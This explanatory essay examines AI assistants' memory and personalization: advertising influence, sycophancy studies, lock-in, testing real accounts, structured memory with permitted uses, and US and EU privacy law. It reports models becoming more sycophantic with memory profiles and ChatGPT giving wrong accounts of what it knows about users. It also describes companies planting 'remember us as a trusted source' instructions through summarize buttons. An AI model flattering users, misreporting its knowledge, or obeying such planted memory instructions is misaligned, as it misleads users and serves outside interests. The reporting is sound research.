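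Bogen's forecast has held up well on the formats and on how soon they would arrive. The evidence does not show that advertisers' money has changed ChatGPT's own answers. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that such influence could work through ranking, framing or omission, which an ad label would not reveal.

### Does memory make influence stronger?

Bogen's argument also assumes that an assistant with a user's history can influence that user more than one without it. The most direct evidence concerns sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For the 2025 paper *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested five models with and without those conversations.

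Giving a model a memory profile, a short summary of what it had learned about the user, produced the largest increases in agreement, including a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also echoed users' viewpoints more, but only when they could infer them accurately from the conversations.

These results partly support Bogen. Agreeing with someone is different from steering them toward a sponsor's product, and flattery might make a model worse at changing a person's mind. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them invented conversations unrelated to the user. Agreement rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so part of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the context window, whoever it is about.

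In a much larger experiment on persuasion, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. Using personal data to tailor the arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to use particular techniques had much larger effects. But the models had only limited information about each person, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from two years of private conversations, or from an ad that arrives just as someone is deciding what to buy.

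A company may be able to manipulate people effectively even if it deletes every memory it has saved about them. The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), an advocacy group that studied AI advertising aimed at young people, argues that a system can place a first-time user in a behavioral group and estimate how persuadable she is within seconds. It does this with models trained on data from millions of other people, often without keeping a lasting record of her.

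Memory also lets outsiders influence users without the involvement of the assistant's maker. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had used more than 50 prompts to try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Some companies put buttons on their websites for summarizing a page with AI. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prepared prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, it could favor that company weeks later, and the user would have no reason to connect the advice with the button.

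Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't measure how often this worked or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Still, these companies were trying to do what Bogen fears the assistants' own makers will do. They could try it without knowing anything about the user, just by adding one false preference to the stored preferences that the assistant treats as the user's own.

Emotional influence is harder to attribute to memory. In an introduction to Bogen's guest essay, Toner mentions chatbots driving users to psychosis, divorce and suicide, "in some cases" with the help of basic personalization. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, distinguishes personalization from personality, the manner a system presents, such as warm, funny or skeptical. A chatbot can flatter users or act like a devoted friend without remembering anything about them.

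This distinction implies that some of the harms people blame on personalized AI would remain if memory were removed. A lonely user can become attached to an affectionate chatbot in one long evening. Memory could deepen the attachment, for example by letting the chatbot ask about last week's breakup, but the chatbot's affectionate manner would still need fixing. The distinction also complicates the sycophancy results, since a model that is already sycophantic may simply use the memory profile as material.

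### Lock-in and portable memory

A company can profit from knowing its users even if it never tries to change what they buy or believe. Bogen points out that language models work in fairly similar ways, so customers can easily leave when a competitor releases a better one. Personal data gives them a reason to stay. A user who switches after two years has to explain their job, family and preferences again, and the new assistant will probably give worse advice until they do. Bogen expects companies to value this "stickiness" whether or not they sell ads.

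The European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that advertising gives companies an incentive to foster emotional dependence, which makes leaving harder. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a friend won't feel that a better model can replace it.

Several companies made switching easier in 2026. Anthropic offers a prompt that users can paste into their old assistant to get a list of what it remembers about them. They then paste the list into Claude, which turns it into memories. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini that can also import past chats. These tools weaken Bogen's claim, because a user can now move much of the background in a few minutes.

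But they are only as good as the old assistant's answer, which may omit details and can't list traits encoded in a user model that nobody can read. A pasted list may also lose the context in which the user shared each fact, so something said in a conversation about health can be imported as a general fact about the person. The old company also keeps its copy unless the user deletes it. Each company gains from helping people switch to its assistant and loses from helping them leave.

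Proposals for portable memory are meant to remove that imbalance. Some would create a common format, so that any assistant could read memories exported from another. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit funded by technology companies, has promoted standards for moving personal data between AI services. Other proposals would keep the memories in a store that the user controls, and each assistant would need the user's permission to access it. Companies would then have to compete more on the quality of their models than on how much they know about a customer. But a single store would hold the user's work emails, blood tests and budgets, and one careless grant of access could expose them all.

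## Accountability: testing, user controls and rules for memory

The central claim that Bogen makes about testing is easiest to see by comparing two accounts, one empty and one with a history.

Suppose a tester opens a new account and asks which jobs would suit someone with ten years in logistics. The assistant suggests managing a warehouse or directing operations. A user with the same experience asks the same question, but the assistant has stored a note about this user's anxiety disorder and leaves out the director's job. The tester could not find this problem by repeating the test, because the new account has no such note.

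The tester would need the second account to find it. They would ask the question many times with the note in place and many times with it removed, because a model's answers vary even with the same input. That would show the note's effect among one person's memories, but the same note might have a different effect in someone else's account.

Bogen sees the same gap in companies' safety frameworks, which focus on a model's capabilities, especially those that threaten national security. The experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues supports her view, since GPT-5's leaks built up over many tasks.

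### Testing with real accounts

Testers can simulate users instead, but that can mislead them in the other direction. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 people in the United States put 13 standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in April and May 2025, with personalization on, and send back the answers. The researchers also simulated users by adding a line such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the prompt.

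With that line, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of simulated White users. In the real accounts, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 people, half of whom were Black.

The researchers tested whether real answers differed by race or gender by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and comparing the actual gap with the gaps that chance produced. Most differences were not statistically significant. But both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods. Preliminary evidence suggests that the cards recommended to men had slightly higher annual fees and the neighborhoods had slightly higher incomes.

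These results support Bogen's case for testing real accounts. They are mildly reassuring about the stereotyping she and Sampson predicted, at least for race and gender in models from early 2025. They are also a reason for some caution about the figures from Mireshghallah and colleagues, whose experiment used fictional people.

Outside researchers have trouble getting this kind of data. Bogen cites Facebook, which in 2021 disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying how personalized ads spread misinformation. Facebook said the research violated users' privacy, but the researchers, hundreds of their peers and regulators disputed this. Official programs for sharing data with researchers have run into mistakes, delays and legal complications. Bogen expects chatbots to be harder to study than social networks because people use them in private, their answers vary, and agents exchange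 data with outside services.

Privacy is a real problem, though it can also be a convenient excuse for a company. Some participants gave Wang and colleagues their saved ChatGPT memories, which included detailed health histories, mentions of illegal drug use and information about friends and children. The researchers did not publish them. They warn that OpenAI's terms, which ban automated extraction of data or output, may prevent proper scrutiny.

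Researchers can get around the companies by recruiting volunteers. Another way is to have people request their own ChatGPT records under EU law, as Dash and colleagues did. Both methods depend on who is willing to take part, and neither lets a researcher change what an assistant has stored and observe the effect across thousands of accounts.

In their January 2026 article, Joshi and Bogen argue that independent researchers should do most of this testing because developers have a financial interest in showing that people want personalization. They also ask developers to test continuously, build automated measurement tools, and find ways for outsiders to test assistants with memory on without exposing users' data. They do not specify how outsiders could do this.

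### A memory with a source and a purpose

The same article contains Bogen's most detailed advice to developers. Shortly before it appeared, her lab released a brief that CDT described in its *December U.S. Newsletter* as an initial roadmap to AI memory that better respects privacy. In February, George Washington University's webinar *Personalization vs. Privacy* (2026) covered a report by Bogen and Joshi on how AI systems remember and act on personal data.

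Joshi and Bogen want developers to structure memory so that software can restrict what each part is used for. In their example, an assistant has stored that a user likes chocolate and that the user has asked about GLP-1s, a class of drugs for diabetes and weight loss. It has also stored a related memory that the user manages diabetes and therefore avoids chocolate. A well-structured system would distinguish the individual facts, the connection between them, and their category, in this case health.

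Each memory would also need its provenance, meaning its source, its time and the context in which the system created it. With a list of permitted uses added, the records might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Memory | Source | Time and context | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User likes chocolate | User's statement | March 2, chat about a birthday cake | Food, gifts, health |
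| User has asked about GLP-1 drugs | User's question | May 9, chat about medication | Health |
| User manages diabetes and avoids chocolate | Inference from the May 9 chat | May 9, background summary | Health |

Now the user asks the assistant to find operations jobs in Chicago and draft the applications. The software labels the request "employment" and searches only the memories permitted for that use. It finds the user's work history but none of these three records. The one about diabetes never enters the context window, so it can't appear in a cover letter or affect which jobs the model suggests.

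This is safer than giving the model everything and telling it to ignore health information, because the model doesn't have to judge how to handle a fact it never receives. The software can also keep a log of the memories it supplied, which a tester could check.

The source of a memory matters too. A question about GLP-1 drugs is weak evidence of diabetes, because the user may want to lose weight or be asking for a relative. If the record is marked as an inference, the assistant can check it with the user. If the user deletes the May 9 chat, the software can find and delete the conclusion drawn from it.

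But the scheme depends on correct labels. If software files "avoids chocolate" under food, any task allowed to use food memories would get a clue about diabetes. Separating memories by category also wouldn't prevent mistakes within a category, such as the one GPT-5 made when writing to the financial aid office. A stricter system would have to list the permitted recipients or tasks for each fact, which would take far more work to get right.

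Joshi and Bogen prefer structured databases to memory stored in a model's parameters because databases are easier to divide and explain. They accept that memory in the parameters might give more personalized answers, but they think developers may need to stay with databases until research catches up.

Keeping memory outside the model, as most assistants do, doesn't guarantee the structure the two want. A user model, for example, has no separate records to label. OpenAI's move from individual saved facts to a compiled summary may also make it harder to trace each statement to its source, even if the summary is more useful.

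Joshi and Bogen credit two early steps toward separating memories but consider both too blunt. Claude keeps separate memories for separate projects, but a project can contain facts with very different sensitivities. OpenAI says it keeps information shared in ChatGPT Health apart from other chats, but this protects only what people share there. A question about GLP-1 drugs in an ordinary chat could still end up in ChatGPT's general memory.

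Claude's current default of not storing topics such as health or religion goes further in one way, because it doesn't depend on the user opening the right project. But it controls only what Claude stores, so a user who turns health memories on for help with meals would still need a separate restriction to keep them out of a job search.

### Controls that users don't know about

Users should also be able to see, edit and delete what an assistant remembers, in a form they can understand. Joshi and Bogen think conversation could be a better way to manage memories than menus and privacy policies, but only once the system has enough structure to report a memory's status accurately.

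Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having people ask ChatGPT whether it knew their name. Among users who had put their name in their standing instructions, ChatGPT said it didn't know it 39% of the time. Among those who hadn't, it gave a name 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. Because of these errors, users can't rely on the assistant to tell them what information it has about them.

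In the same study, 68% of active ChatGPT users didn't know it had a "memory bank", an editable list of saved memories. Among those whose list already contained memories, 55% didn't know. After looking at their memories, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might.

At first, 91% said they would use memory in future, but only 26% said so at the end of the study, after seeing personalized answers to the standard questions. The researchers had asked everyone to enable personalization for the study, so some may just have wanted their old settings back. The sample skewed toward people aged 25 to 44 who were probably more experienced with technology than average, which makes the 68% more striking. Awareness may have risen since, as OpenAI and Google have added memory summaries.

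Joshi and Bogen say user controls alone can't protect privacy. They want providers to set strong defaults, define which memories a system may create and use, process data on the user's device where possible, and consider limiting collection until better safeguards exist.

Apple comes closest on device processing. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Apple Intelligence handles what it can on the device and sends harder requests to servers designed so that Apple can't read them. This design limits how much history Apple can keep for personalization, and it doesn't cover requests the user chooses to send to ChatGPT. It also addresses a different risk from mixing, since an assistant that runs entirely on a phone could still mention the owner's diabetes in a cover letter.

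Companies are moving the other way on data collection. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT record which apps and websites a person uses. Bogen, by then CDT's chief technologist, told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the more natural its further requests for private details will feel. If she is right, letting users decide on each disclosure protects them less as memory grows.

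### What Bogen asks of lawmakers, and what the law requires

Bogen wants legal limits on how companies use personal data, and she warns against relying on "voluntary efforts or halfhearted regulation". She bases this on social media, where companies kept engagement measures central to ranking despite having responsible-AI teams and receiving damning reports from regulators.

This is much less specific than her advice to developers. She doesn't draft a rule, list forbidden uses or say which agency should enforce them. One could use her article with Joshi to build a rule such as a ban on using health memories in job or insurance tasks without the user's specific permission. An auditor could then check the permitted uses and the log. Without such records, the ban would be hard to enforce.

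The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about their data. This gives privacy promises some legal force, but each company decides what to promise. California and some other states give people rights to see and delete personal data. Federal law bans discrimination in housing and credit, but Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's recommendations.

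The gap is clearest for health data. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. It typically does not cover consumer AI health tools, as CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* notes. HIPAA protects a blood-test result in a doctor's records, but usually not the copy a patient pastes into a chatbot.

New bills may not close this gap. In *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, Zweifel-Keegan notes that dozens of state chatbot bills deal with safety, while privacy provisions are less common. The pattern is similar in Congress.

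The EU goes much further. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, must collect it for specified purposes and may keep only what those purposes require. People can request a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. Health data and other special categories get stricter protection, and companies often need explicit consent to process them.

Purpose limitation could keep information about a user's diabetes separate from their job search, as Joshi and Bogen want, depending on how broadly a company can define the purpose. If "personalizing responses" counts as a single purpose, it could cover both the meal plan and the job application. If the law requires narrower purposes, developers would need something like the permitted-use field.

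EU law could still apply to memory kept on a phone. *Memory as cookies?*, published in February 2026, examines whether the EU's cookie rules could cover it. Those rules require consent before a service stores or reads information on someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for something the user requested.

### The case for regulating outcomes

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made the opposing case in May 2026. Daniel Castro's central principle in ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* is to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". He cites Joshi and Bogen's article as an example of current concerns about AI memory.

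Castro argues that personalization can increase people's autonomy. People have limited time and attention, so a system that remembers their needs and narrows the options helps them get what they want. Rules that require repeated permission for routine uses would bring back the chores that memory removes. Castro also blames the GDPR for reducing investment in European startups and favoring large companies that can afford to comply.

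Castro expects many worries about AI memory to fade, as fears about radio tags did. In the 2000s, activists called the radio tags in products "spy chips" and warned of mass surveillance, but the tags ended up mostly in warehouses, toll systems and contactless cards. Castro also points out that people keep adopting personalized products while telling pollsters they worry about privacy.

Bogen's earlier research found that personalized advertising can discriminate, and she writes that such systems have withheld information about housing based on stereotypes. Some fears about personalization faded and others came true, so past experience doesn't settle what will happen with assistants.

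The evidence from adoption is also weaker than it looks, because using ChatGPT doesn't show that someone accepts its memory if they don't know it has one. Castro could reply that in every demographic group Wang and colleagues surveyed, more than half said they would turn on each form of personalization they were offered. That suggests real demand, but the later drop from 91% to 26% suggests that what people say they want in the abstract doesn't reliably predict how they react once they see personalization working.

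The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. ITIF also wants people to be able to view and delete memories and move them to other services, and it supports action against discrimination and manipulation. They disagree mainly about whether to restrict uses in advance or only after demonstrable harm.

Punishing harmful outcomes works better when the victims can tell that something happened. A person who never sees the director's job doesn't know to complain, and a regulator has nothing to investigate unless someone compares many accounts. Castro's six principles include transparency for consumers but not access for researchers. Without that access, the policy would miss many of the outcomes that concern Bogen.

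### What separation would cost

Castro's argument about usefulness is stronger. Someone with diabetes may want a job with predictable meal breaks, and an assistant that can't use the health record will miss this unless the user mentions it again. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes managing a chronic condition or supporting a family member as long projects that need continuity. Such projects involve work, travel, money and food, so strict walls would often separate related facts.

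The experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues suggests that restricting which memories a model can use could make it much less useful. Their strict retrieval threshold stopped the leaks but made models fail almost every question that needed a memory. But selecting memories by similarity is cruder than checking permitted uses, so the result is more a warning about such checks than an estimate of their effect.

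No single set of boundaries would suit everyone. When Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions for when a chatbot should personalize, 22% wanted to keep personalization out of work and 9% wanted it only for work. Many instructions were too vague to follow, and people's general rules didn't always match their choices on particular questions.

A default with exceptions would have fewer drawbacks than a fixed barrier. The assistant could keep health memories out of job searches unless the user allowed them for that search, and use the fact about chocolate freely when suggesting a dessert. It would ask the user for permission only before using a sensitive memory in a consequential task. Castro's proportionality principle is compatible with this approach because it distinguishes everyday conveniences from personalization that involves sensitive decisions.
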